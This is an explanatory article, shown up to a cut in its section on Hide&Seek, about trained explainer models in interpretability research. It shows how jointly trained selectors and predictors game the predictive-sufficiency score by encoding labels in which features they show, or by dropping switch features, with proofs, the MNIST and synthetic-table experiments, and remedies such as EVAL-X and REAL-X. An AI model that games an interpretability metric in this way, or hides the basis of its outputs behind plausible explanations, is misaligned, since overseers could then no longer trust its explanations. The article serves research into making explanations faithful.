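# What happens when explainer models are trained to score well on an interpretability metric

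## How explainer models are trained and scored

Interpretability research in machine learning tries to find out what a model's outputs are based on. A neural network that reads a knee x-ray or a film review turns its input into a prediction through a very large number of arithmetic steps, none of which explains the prediction. Researchers use several kinds of tools to find an explanation. One kind is an *explainer*, a model trained to explain data, another model's outputs or another model's internal state. Some explainers highlight pixels in an image, some pick out words in a text or columns in a table, and some write sentences.

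Training an explainer model requires a way to score its explanations, but there are rarely correct explanations to compare them with. The usual solution is to give a second model only the explanation and measure how well that model predicts the correct label. This measure is called *predictive sufficiency*. A computer can calculate it for millions of examples without human ratings, but a high score does not necessarily mean that the explainer explains well.

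### One film review, two networks

The easiest explainers to follow are *selectors*, which choose a subset of the input as the explanation. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses film reviews. One review, whose correct label is "negative", calls a film "unrealistic, boring and way too long".

Suppose a selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of staying in. A random draw from those probabilities produces a mask, a string of ones and zeros with one digit per word. If the ones fall on "unrealistic", "boring", "too" and "long", a placeholder replaces every other word. The *predictor*, a second network, receives this mostly blank text and outputs probabilities for "negative" and "positive". The four words stay at their original positions, so the predictor also receives the pattern of blanks.

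The placeholder varies between papers. Chen and colleagues replace the numbers representing a word with zeros. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a special mask token, a value that no real input can take, so that the predictor can distinguish a blank from data.

Training then compares the predictor's output with the true label and adjusts both networks. In the general form that Jethani and colleagues give, the two networks together maximise

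$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x)}\Big[\log q_{\text{pred}}\big(y\mid m(x,s)\big)-\lambda\,|s|\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the review, $y$ its label, $s$ the mask that the selector $q_{\text{sel}}$ draws, and $m(x,s)$ the review after masking. The first term is the log of the probability that the predictor $q_{\text{pred}}$ gives to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. The second term is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each selected word.

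If $\lambda$ is 0.01, four words that bring the probability of "negative" to 0.90 score log 0.90 − 0.04, about −0.145. Ten words that bring it to 0.95 score log 0.95 − 0.10, about −0.151. The second score is slightly lower, so training favours the four words. Without the per-word penalty, the selector could keep the whole review.

The predictor learns through the usual small changes to its parameters that reduce its error. The selector is harder to train because each word is either in or out, so the mask can't change gradually. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) sampled a few masks for each text and shifted the selector's probabilities towards the ones that did well. Chen and colleagues instead gave each word a weight during training that lies near zero or one but can vary continuously, which allows the error signal to pass through the mask to the selector.

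In *joint training*, the explainer and the predictor that reads its explanations learn at the same time, each adapting to the other. Lei and colleagues intended this, and write that their objective favours summaries that "work well with the associated encoder it is trained with", where "encoder" means the predictor.

### Why train an explainer at all

One reason to train an explainer is speed. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two popular methods that involve no training, explain a single prediction by running the model thousands of times on altered copies of the input. A trained selector needs only one run of one network. When Chen and colleagues timed the methods on 10,000 inputs, the selector was much faster, even with its training time included. Jethani and colleagues call trained explainers "amortized" explanation methods, after the accounting term, because most of the computation happens during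 training and each new explanation then requires very little.

The other advantage is that nobody has to write or mark up explanations for the explainer to copy. Lei and colleagues trained on beer reviews whose writers had also given star ratings for appearance, smell and palate, and the ratings were the only supervision. Besides penalizing each word kept, their objective penalizes each switch between kept and dropped words, which pushes the selector towards whole phrases. They tested it on 994 held-out reviews in which annotators had marked which aspect each sentence discussed. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the text, and 96% of the words it kept were in sentences about appearance. For an attention model, which weights words instead of choosing them, the figure was 81% with about the same amount of text. For palate, the selector's figure fell to 80%. This was a strong result for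 a system trained without any example explanations, but the test only shows that the words came from the right sentences, not how the predictor gets from those words to a rating.

Even when the aim is to explain an existing classifier, the masked review is given to a new predictor. Jethani and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on whole reviews has not been trained on texts made mostly of blanks, so its output on them may mean very little. Training a new predictor on masked inputs avoids this problem, but in joint training the only masked inputs it learns from are the ones its own selector makes.

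### The main families

Lei and colleagues' design started a line of work on *rationales*, the words or sentences that a selector picks from a text. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) still describes the same pair of networks. The predictor's error measures how informative a rationale is, and penalties discourage long rationales and scattered words.

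The method of Chen and colleagues, L2X (for "learning to explain"), works on any kind of input and explains a model that already exists. Its stated target is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another; here the two things are the selected features $X_S$ and the model's output $Y$. Up to a constant, that quantity equals the expected value of $\log P(Y\mid X_S)$. Nobody can compute the true $P$ for every possible subset, so a predictor $Q$ stands in for it, and a standard inequality guarantees that

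$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y\mid X_S)\big]$$

with equality when $Q$ matches $P$. Raising the predictor's score therefore raises a floor under the information. L2X fixes the number of selected features in advance, at ten words in the film-review experiment, instead of charging for each. INVASE, from Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, lets the number vary from one input to the next and adds a third "baseline" network to help train the selector.

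Concept-based models give explanations in terms of concepts that people chose beforehand. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that first predict named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Their results also show why people like joint training, where both parts are trained together. On identifying bird species, the error rate was 19.9% with joint training and 24.3% when the concept part was trained first and the label part afterwards. On the x-rays, the two procedures did equally well.

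The newest family of explainer models describes a language model's internal state in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation (a list of numbers from inside the network) in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The score is how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anthropic's account for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that this score is used because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so a description can't be checked directly.

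### Explaining the data and explaining a model

The $y$ in the objective can be either the reviewer's own verdict or the output of a trained classifier. With the reviewer's verdict, the selector looks for words that go with good or bad verdicts, so it explains the data. With the classifier's output, it explains the classifier, including its mistakes. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, one review calls a Bollywood film a "rookie mistake", but their classifier labelled the review positive. An explanation of the data should point to the complaints, while an explanation of the classifier should point to whatever led the classifier to choose "positive", even if that is a poor reason.

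Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither aim is better in general. They compared two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among features. In one test, they trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. One version gave body mass index no credit because the model did not use it, while the other gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use.

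A person refused a loan wants the version that is true to the model. When the researchers reset applicants' features in the order that version suggested, the predicted risk of default fell much further than with the other version. A biologist looking for genes behind a drug response has little interest in any particular model. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the version that spreads credit across correlated features recovered more of the true ones. The trained explainer in *ExplainerPFN* (2026) works from data and predictions without any access to the model, so its explanations can only be true to the data.

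The system of Lei and colleagues differs slightly because the selector and predictor together are the model that needs explaining. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) calls such models self-explanatory, in contrast to post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model from outside. The selected words can still misrepresent the basis for a self-explanatory model's prediction, because the selector processes the whole text even though the predictor receives only those words.

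### Convincing and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They imagine a judge who receives a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. Because the judge takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst thing to provide.

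Researchers can easily mistake a useful explanation for a faithful one, even in a careful experiment. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could take a sensible-looking highlight as a sign to trust the answer, even though every highlight is random. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor human opinion can establish faithfulness, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation.

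Chen and colleagues showed paid annotators only the ten words L2X selected from each review and asked them for the sentiment. The annotators' answers matched the classifier's output 84.4% of the time, against 83.3% in earlier work where people had the full review. The ten words therefore usually convey the classifier's sentiment to a human reader, but they may not be the words the classifier relied on. The sentence annotations for the beer reviews have the same limitation, since they record where a person would look.

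Predictive sufficiency seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't rely on human opinion. L2X also does well on this measure. When Chen and colleagues blanked out everything but the ten words L2X had selected and ran the original classifier again, it gave the same answer as before for over 90% of reviews. But this kind of score depends on whether a model can recover the answer from the explanation, which can happen for more than one reason.

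Camburu gives a toy example of a selector and predictor that rate film reviews from −1 to 1. If the review contains "very good", the selector keeps only "very" and the predictor outputs 1. If it contains "not good", the selector keeps only "not" and the predictor outputs −0.8. Both ratings are sensible and both explanations are as short as possible, but neither explanation includes "good", the word that decides the outcome in each case. The two networks share a convention that produces sensible ratings without showing the reader the reason for them.

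The objective does not rule out such conventions. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) points out that an explanation of this kind contains both the values of the selected inputs and the fact that the selector chose those inputs and not others. A person reading the highlighted words attends mostly to the values, but the predictor can use both. An explainer may therefore score well on predictability without giving a good explanation.

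## Why the training objective rewards hiding the answer

The choice of which inputs to show can carry more information than most labels contain. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 pixels each. A selector that keeps one pixel has 784 possible masks, so its choice can convey up to log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the position of a single pixel can encode the digit even if the pixel itself is plain black background. A selector that keeps five pixels has about 2.4 trillion possible masks, enough to convey up to about 41 bits.

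Jethani and colleagues give the general formula. A selector that keeps at most $n$ of $D$ features can send the predictor up to

$$\log_2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{D}{i}$$

bits through the mask alone. The sum counts the possible masks, starting with the one that keeps nothing. It works the same way for text. Choosing four words from a hundred-word review conveys up to 22 bits, and a verdict of "positive" or "negative" takes one.

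The predictor can use this information only if it can tell which inputs are missing. A special mask token makes that easy, but ordinary numbers work too. Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026) point out in *Hide&Seek* that a continuous measurement almost never equals any particular value exactly. So a masked column filled with zeros or with its average is just as recognisable as one filled with a special token.

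### Why one feature is enough

Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective, at least at its optimum, favours a selector that encodes the label in its choice of features. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty grows with every feature kept. Under those assumptions, when the selector and predictor jointly maximise the objective, the selector keeps at most one feature per input.

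The proof constructs such a selector and predictor. The selector receives the whole input, so it can determine the class by itself. It then keeps one feature that stands for that class, such as the top-left pixel for every 0 and the pixel next to it for every 1. The predictor learns which pixel stands for which class and gives the correct class a probability of 1. The log-probability term is then zero, its maximum, so selecting more features would only increase the penalty.

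On the film reviews, a selector can score much higher by encoding the verdict in whether it keeps a word. With a penalty of 0.01 per word, a selector that kept four informative words scored about −0.145. Another selector could keep nothing when a review is negative and only the first word, whatever it is, when the review is positive. If the full review always determines the verdict, the predictor can then identify the verdict with certainty, and the only penalty is 0.01 for each positive review. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the average score is −0.005. Keeping even one meaningful word per review would double the average penalty.

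Lemma 1 concerns only the number of features kept. If one value determines the label, as a decisive laboratory result might, keeping only that value is a good explanation. But nobody can recognise a digit from the brightness of one pixel, so on MNIST the optimum has to rely on the code.

A companion lemma extends the argument to labels that the input doesn't fully determine. In this case, the mask works as an index into a list of probability forecasts. An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 masks of two pixels or fewer, so these masks can index that many different forecasts. In a two-class problem, forecasts in steps of one percentage point need only 101 entries, so the 784 single-pixel masks are more than enough. This lemma is weaker than Lemma 1 because it shows only that a selector and predictor could work this way, not that they would outscore every alternative.

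L2X has no per-word penalty, but its mask can also carry a code. Chen and colleagues intend its score to measure the information in the selected features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that it does so only if the predictor's output equals the probability of the label given the selected values. Joint training instead pushes the output towards the probability of the label given both the selected values and the mask, because the predictor receives both. A high score may therefore come partly or wholly from information in the mask.

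The problem can also arise with explainers that don't output masks. Jethani and colleagues mention one that outputs the coefficients of a small linear model for each input, and those coefficients could encode the label just as well as a pattern of pixels.

### Features that act as switches

A selector can also mislead when every feature it shows is relevant. For example, a model might predict whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood test for heart injury, helps determine which other inputs are useful. If troponin is abnormal, images of the heart are informative about the patient's chances. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest x-ray may be more useful. Jethani and colleagues use this case to illustrate what they call a control flow feature. The broader term *switch feature* covers any input that determines which other inputs matter, or that matters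 only by being above or below a threshold.

A selector can read the troponin result, show the appropriate scan and leave troponin out. The predictor loses no accuracy, because the explanation includes a heart scan only when troponin is abnormal. A doctor reading the explanation would see a relevant scan but would not learn that a blood test made it relevant.

Lemma 2 turns this into a general claim. It assumes that the label comes from a decision tree in which each final branch uses a different set of features. For an input $x$, let $S(x)$ be the features in its final branch and $C(x)$ the switch features on the way there. The proof compares a selector that keeps both groups with one that keeps only $S(x)$. Both allow perfect modelling of the label's probabilities, so the log-probability terms cancel. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per feature, the difference in score is

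$$\text{score}(S)-\text{score}(S\cup C)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,|C(x)|$$

which is positive whenever there are switch features to drop. In the hospital example, leaving out troponin gains $\lambda$ for every patient.

Jethani and colleagues conclude that the optimum never selects switch features. This goes slightly beyond their proof, which compares two particular selectors and shows that the one without switches scores higher. Some third selector might beat both. By Lemma 1, when the input determines the label, the optimum keeps at most one feature, and that feature could be troponin itself, serving as an arbitrary sign for "will survive". The practical conclusion that the objective penalises an explanation for including the switch still holds.

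The assumption that each branch uses a different set of features is more restrictive. If both branches use the same features in different ways, the selected set doesn't reveal the branch, and Lemma 2 doesn't apply. Ellinson and colleagues remove this restriction, and their result also covers numerical outputs and any number of classes.

The main example is a café. Below 20 °C, its profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. At 20 °C or above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature matters every day, but only in whether it is below 20 °C. A good explanation of the day's profit should therefore always include temperature.

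The theorem compares the loss that designers intend with the loss that training actually minimises. Let $x_S$ be the values of the selected features and $z$ the whole input after masking, with a fixed value in every gap. Then

$$\ell_{\text{intended}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x)\,\|\,Q(Y\mid x_S)\big)+\lambda|S(x)|\Big]$$

$$\ell_{\text{actual}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x)\,\|\,Q(Y\mid z)\big)+\lambda|S(x)|\Big]$$

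where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities $Q$ are from the true ones $P$. The two formulas look almost identical, but $z$ also shows which features are missing.

The selector and predictor that minimise the intended loss use the temperature every day, because the theorem assumes a penalty too small to exclude any important feature. Changing the selector to leave out the temperature on warm days, and the predictor to treat a blank as "20 °C or above", keeps the predictions the same, since the exact temperature never mattered. The selector now keeps one feature fewer on every warm day, so the actual loss falls by $\lambda$ times the share of warm days. The intended solution therefore does not minimise the actual loss.

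If 70% of days are warm, this pair of networks leaves temperature out of 70% of its explanations. Leaving it out on cold days instead also works, but affects only 30% of explanations. In general, suppose a switch feature's range divides into cells, such as "below 20 °C" and "20 °C or above", and the label depends only on the cell. Then some selector and predictor score better than the intended pair while omitting the switch at a rate equal to the probability of its most likely cell. With two cells, this guarantees a rate of at least 50%, but with ten equally likely cells it guarantees only 10%.

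This rate is a lower bound on how much omission the objective can reward, and the café example allows more. The café sells different sets of products on warm and cold days, so the selected products already reveal the weather, and by the reasoning of Lemma 2 the selector can leave out temperature every day. The new theorem is most useful for a café that sells the same products all year but earns different margins on them in warm weather. In that case the products don't reveal the temperature, but leaving the temperature blank still can. The theorem also covers Ellinson and colleagues' simpler case of an ice cream seller who makes sales only at 25 °C or above, where temperature affects the outcome directly.

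### A definition of encoding

These proofs each deal with a particular construction. Puli and colleagues define encoding for any rule that selects inputs, however someone arrived at the rule. Write $v$ for the set of selected inputs and $a$ for their values. Let $E_v$ equal 1 if the rule chose exactly the set $v$, and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

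$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\;\neq\;P(y\mid x_v=a)$$

The right-hand side gives the label's probabilities given the selected values alone. The left-hand side also conditions on the rule having selected them. If this changes the probabilities, the label depends on the selection even given the selected values, and the explanation encodes.

Suppose there are three independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label copies the first coin if the third is 1 and the second coin if the third is 0. The selector shows whichever coin the label copies and never shows the third. If the explanation is "the first coin is 1", that value by itself gives a 75% chance that the label is 1, because the label copies this coin half the time and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 the rest of the time. But the selector shows the first coin only when the label copies it, so the predictor can predict the label with certainty. The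 extra certainty comes from the value of the third coin, which a reader never sees.

Puli and colleagues prove that a rule can encode only if the selected values leave some doubt about whether the rule would have selected them, and resolving that doubt would provide information about the label. A rule that always shows the same inputs leaves no doubt, so it can't encode. A rule that picks between two inputs based on pure noise does leave doubt, because the values don't reveal which input it would pick, but it doesn't encode because its pick is unrelated to the label.

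The paper describes three forms of encoding, the simplest of which is by *position*. For example, a system that explains whether a patient has bacterial pneumonia or a common cold could examine all the symptoms and test results, then show the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither is relevant to the diagnosis, but a predictor that learns the convention can still diagnose as accurately as one with the full record, because showing the height now indicates pneumonia. The optimum in Lemma 1 works the same way when no single value determines the label.

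Encoding by *prediction* is harder to spot because the selected input points towards the label. The selector predicts the label from the full input, then shows the part that would suggest that label most strongly on its own. Puli and colleagues use reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The phrase "not great" is the verdict on the film, but the selector shows "terrible", which sounds more negative. In their example, the fourth word can also be "terrible" in a favourable review, when the day was terrible but the film was good. If the four possible reviews are equally common, "terrible" in that position goes with a bad verdict two times in three. Since the selector shows the word only when the verdict is bad, the predictor can learn that it always means a bad verdict. A person checking this explanation would probably approve of it, although the highlighted word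 describes the day rather than the film.

The last form is the *omitted switch*, which Puli and colleagues call marginal encoding. Troponin and the three coins are examples. The explanation includes only relevant inputs but omits the input that makes them relevant. A reader could wrongly conclude that the omitted inputs don't matter, or be confused when the explanation switches from one scan to another although neither scan has changed.

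Joint training rewards encoding, but explanations that nobody trained to score well can also encode, since the definition of encoding doesn't refer to training. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model, which weights its inputs before combining them. Its predictions are as good as the data allow, but an explanation consisting of its most heavily weighted input still encodes, because a switch feature controls the weights and doesn't receive the largest one.

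If an explanation doesn't encode, the probability of the label given the explanation is the same as its probability given the displayed values. The paper sums this up as "what you see is what you get". If a predictor does well with such an explanation, the displayed values account for its performance.

### Label leakage and feature leakage

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) takes a similar approach but sets a stricter standard. A selector has *label leakage* if knowing that it selected particular features changes the probability of the label, given the values of those features. This is essentially Puli and colleagues' condition. A selector has *feature leakage* if knowing the selection changes the probabilities of the values it left out.

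Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a label that is their sum.

| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Normally, knowing only that the first feature is 1 leaves the sum at either 1 or 2. With this selector, an explanation that shows only that the first feature is 1 also reveals that the sum is 2, which is label leakage, and that the hidden second feature is 1, which is feature leakage. Each of the four inputs gets a different explanation, so a predictor can always recover the label and both features, even though the selector hides 62.5% of the values.

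The standards differ on the noise-driven selector, which chooses between two inputs based on the sign of an irrelevant third. Puli and colleagues count it as free of encoding because the choice gives no information about the label. But the choice reveals the sign of the hidden third input, so the selector has feature leakage by the stricter standard. Oosterhuis and colleagues justify that standard partly by arguing that a selector that reveals hidden values hasn't really excluded them. They also argue that hidden values usually correlate with the label, so revealing them tends to reveal the label too.

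The two definitions lead to a test for leakage. A selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects. Finding two inputs that share the selected values but have different probabilities of producing that selection is enough to prove leakage. For example, two patients of the same height, one with pneumonia and one with a cold, would show that the selector that shows height for pneumonia leaks.

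If a selector must show exactly one feature, and every combination of feature values can occur, it can pass this test only by choosing without looking at the patient. The chance of showing a patient's temperature may depend only on the temperature, and the chance of showing the pulse only on the pulse. These chances must add up to 1 for every patient. If a fever raised the chance of showing temperature, the chance of showing something else would have to fall, but that chance isn't allowed to depend on the fever. So all the chances must be constant. Oosterhuis and colleagues accept this and propose selecting in steps. The selector makes its first pick without seeing any values, and each later pick may use only the values already shown. For example, it could show troponin first and then use the result to choose a scan.

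This standard rules out much of what people want from a highlight. If a selector picks "boring" because no other word in the review is as strong, its choice depends on the other words and reveals something about them. That explanation fails the same test as one in which height stands for pneumonia, though it is much less misleading. Both definitions are all-or-nothing, so a verdict of "leakage" or "encoding" does not by itself show how badly an explanation misleads. The definition a paper uses also matters. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X, a selector whose predictor learns from random masks, as free of leakage, while Puli and colleagues and Oosterhuis and colleagues both report finding the problem in its selections.

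*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses "label leakage" in yet another sense. It studies methods that receive the correct label and then explain why it applies, which lets them leave out whatever counts against the label. In its example, the full discharge note gives a patient a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but dropping the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" can make that chance look like 80%. Such an explanation can predict the label better than the complete input does, because it contains information from outside the input. The selectors in this section never receive the label when they explain a new case. Their masks can pass on the whole input's information about the label, but on average they can't predict the label better than the whole input does.

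### What the proofs leave open

None of these results shows that a real training run will produce a code. They describe the best possible score, or a pair of networks that beats the intended one, and training may find neither. Ellinson and colleagues note that their bound is an existence result and that training can settle into a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve. Selecting useful features may also be easier to learn than a code, especially early on, before the predictor has learned to interpret one.

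Ordinary updates to the two networks could plausibly lead the selector to encode the digit in its choice of pixels. Suppose that, by chance, the selector keeps a certain corner pixel slightly more often for 7s than for other digits. The predictor can reduce its error by treating the pixel's presence as weak evidence of a 7. The selector then scores better by keeping the pixel for more 7s, which makes the evidence stronger. Jethani and colleagues attribute encoding to this kind of mutual adaptation, but their lemmas don't establish how often it happens or how long it takes.

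In the paper's experiments, selectors kept the switch feature in some cases where, by Lemma 2, the optimal selector would drop it. The paper attributes this to incomplete optimisation in INVASE. L2X selects a fixed number of features, which can be more than it needs, and including the switch then makes no difference to the objective.

If that reading is right, some of the better explanations came from training that fell short of its objective. Jethani and colleagues warn that this limits a practical remedy, in which a developer trains many selectors jointly with their predictors and uses an outside test to pick the one that encodes least. Where the optimal selector encodes, this search works only to the extent that the optimisation was poor, and a better optimiser would leave fewer good selectors to find.

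## Experiments on images and tables

Only experiments can show whether training produces such codes. The usual score can't detect them, because a predictor trained alongside a selector also learns any code the selector uses. The experiments therefore need an *independent evaluator*, a model that scores explanations but was never trained on the outputs of the explainer it scores.

### A predictor trained on random masks

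Jethani and colleagues built such a model and called it EVAL-X. To train it, they flip a fair coin for every feature of an input, hide the features that come up tails, and adjust the network to predict the label from the rest. In symbols, training looks for the predictor $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\Big[\log q\big(y\mid m(x,r)\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the mask of coin flips and $m(x,r)$ is the input after masking. This is the joint objective with coins in place of the selector and no penalty for the number of features.

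The coin flips don't depend on the input, so the mask carries no information about the label. For any mask, the network therefore scores best when it outputs $P(y\mid x_r)$, the probability of the label given the displayed values. A jointly trained predictor's output also depends on which features the selector chose. So if a selector's explanations predict the label well under its own predictor but badly under EVAL-X, the difference probably comes from the mask.

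That reading assumes that EVAL-X is accurate on the masks that selectors produce. Eleven columns allow only 2,048 masks, so in a table of 10,000 rows each mask comes up about five times per pass through the data. Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of columns. An image of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible masks, too many for such a check. Masks drawn by coin flips also keep 392 pixels on average and almost never fewer than 300, so EVAL-X has to extrapolate when a selector keeps only a few.

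### One pixel per digit

On the MNIST handwritten digits, the predictor that L2X trained alongside its selector classified 96.0% of images correctly from a single pixel each. EVAL-X, given the same pixels, classified 11.4% correctly. Always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set, would have done equally well, since 1s make up a little over 11% of its images.

Extrapolation hardly matters here. One pixel's brightness gives too little information about the digit, so L2X's 96.0% must come almost entirely from the pixel's position. Ordinary training had produced the kind of code that Lemma 1 describes.

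The results for the other selectors are less extreme. BASE-X is the paper's own jointly trained baseline, and REAL-X is its redesign.

| Selector | Training | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Joint | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Joint | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Joint | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Predictor trained separately | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A developer who went by the usual score would choose L2X, which comes last under EVAL-X. INVASE and BASE-X lose 43 and 36 percentage points, but EVAL-X still does far better than guessing on their selections. The selected pixels evidently contain some real information about the digit, and much of the rest comes from which pixels were chosen. Jethani and colleagues attribute part of INVASE's digit result to poor optimisation, so that result is not a clean measure of how much the INVASE objective rewards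 encoding.

### Tables with a switch

With images, people can disagree about what a good explanation would contain. Synthetic tables avoid this problem because researchers write the rule that produces the label. The benchmark that Jethani and colleagues and the later papers share has eleven columns of random numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. In one of its datasets, the chance of a positive label is $1/(1+e^{U})$, with

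$$U=\begin{cases}x_1x_2 & \text{if } x_{11}<0\\[2pt] x_3^2+x_4^2+x_5^2+x_6^2-4 & \text{if } x_{11}\ge 0\end{cases}$$

Column 11 is the switch, and its sign matters in every row. Two further datasets use the same switch with other pairs of rules.

Jointly trained selectors often leave out the switch, column 11. When Oosterhuis and colleagues ran the benchmark, L2X selected column 11 in 56.5% of rows on the dataset above, and INVASE in 56%. On another of the three datasets, the rates were 51.0% and 40.7%. Ellinson and colleagues ran all three datasets 20 times and found medians of about 58% for L2X and 51% for INVASE. Column 11 is negative half the time, so by their theorem a code can drop it from 50% of explanations without losing accuracy.

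INVASE's other scores fit this account closely. In the third dataset, every row has five relevant columns. A selector that finds all five in half of the rows, and misses only the switch in the other half, finds 90% of the relevant columns on average, which matches INVASE's median. When Ellinson and colleagues restored the switch by hand wherever INVASE had dropped it, the figure rose to 99.9%. INVASE had therefore learned which columns matter, and almost every relevant column it left out was the switch, the one column that a code can replace.

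L2X's 58% is weaker evidence because L2X had to select five of the eleven columns, and choosing at random would include the switch 45% of the time. Between 47% and 65% of the columns it selected were irrelevant, depending on the dataset. It may simply have learned little from 10,000 rows, since it found far more of the relevant columns with a million rows.

The switch can also be missing from far more than half of the explanations. In one run with slightly correlated columns, INVASE selected it in only 5.9% of rows. This is consistent with Lemma 2, because the two branches of the rule use different columns. A single run is weak evidence of how often this happens.

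Developers can't fix this by tuning the penalty in the usual way, which is to pick the one that gives the best predictions. Ellinson and colleagues found settings at which INVASE predicted the label well but selected the wrong columns. They used the penalty from the original INVASE paper, and report that tuning it for prediction would have made the selections worse. In another test, they added 89 columns of noise and tuned the penalty in the usual way. On the simplest dataset, where only two columns matter, INVASE then scored 0 out of 100 for finding the right columns. Halving the penalty would have raised the score to 100, but only someone who already knew the right columns could have known to do that.

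### REAL-X: train the predictor first

The most direct remedy is to stop the predictor from adapting to the selector. REAL-X does this in two stages:

1. Train a predictor on random masks, in the same way as EVAL-X.
2. Train a selector to choose as few features as possible while that predictor still gives the correct label a high probability.

The predictor learns to predict labels from masked inputs before the selector has any influence on it. This prevents the feedback between them that could teach the predictor to treat a corner pixel as a sign for 7.

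On digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. This drop was far smaller than that of any jointly trained selector, though REAL-X was about two points less accurate than L2X. On the synthetic tables, Oosterhuis et al. and Ellinson et al. both found that REAL-X essentially always selected the switch.

EVAL-X is not a neutral test for REAL-X, though, because both predictors are trained the same way, so REAL-X's selector learns to do well on something very close to the test. The seven points REAL-X still loses may have a related cause. A selector trained against one fixed network can exploit that network's particular errors, and a second network trained the same way will make different ones.

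In the chest x-ray experiments, the task is to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, which doctors judge mainly from the width of the heart compared with the chest. *Can We Learn to Explain Chest X-Rays?*, a forerunner of the 2021 study, reports that selectors encode predictions even in this simple task and omit the important features. In the 2021 study, EVAL-X classified 52.3% of the x-rays correctly from INVASE's selections, about as well as a coin toss. Jethani and colleagues also had two radiologists rank the methods' selections, and the rankings favoured REAL-X.

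The radiologists could recognise pixels unrelated to the heart, so they could catch a code made of arbitrary positions. But expert rankings measure only plausibility, and a selection that encodes by prediction can look plausible.

REAL-X also needs a predictor that is accurate for every subset of features, which is difficult because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Ellinson and colleagues add that when coin flips decide which features the predictor sees in training, it learns mostly from inputs with about half the features present, while a good explanation may contain far fewer. In their tests, REAL-X lost accuracy quickly as the penalty for each selected feature rose, and it predicted best when it kept the most features.

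This makes the penalty hard to choose, because a low one lets more irrelevant columns into explanations and a high one makes the predictor work with inputs it has rarely seen. Ellinson and colleagues set it at 0.15 for the dataset with the formula above, and 15% of the columns that REAL-X selected were irrelevant. Oosterhuis and colleagues set it at 0.05, and 41.9% of the selected columns were irrelevant. Puli and colleagues later found that REAL-X encodes when explanations must be short.

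### Hide&Seek: fill the gaps with random values

One advantage of joint training is that the predictor specialises in the explanations it will receive. Hide&Seek (Ellinson and colleagues, ICML 2026) keeps joint training but fills every gap with a plausible value, which is meant to make the mask unreadable.

The system has two small networks. The first, Hide, reads a row and gives each feature $j$ a weight $m_j$ between 0 and 1. The system then draws a replacement value $\hat x_j$ at random from the same column in the training data and mixes the two:

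$$z_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat x_j$$

A weight of 1 keeps the true value, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely. The second network, Seek, predicts the label from the mixed row. After training, a feature counts as selected if its weight is above 0.5.

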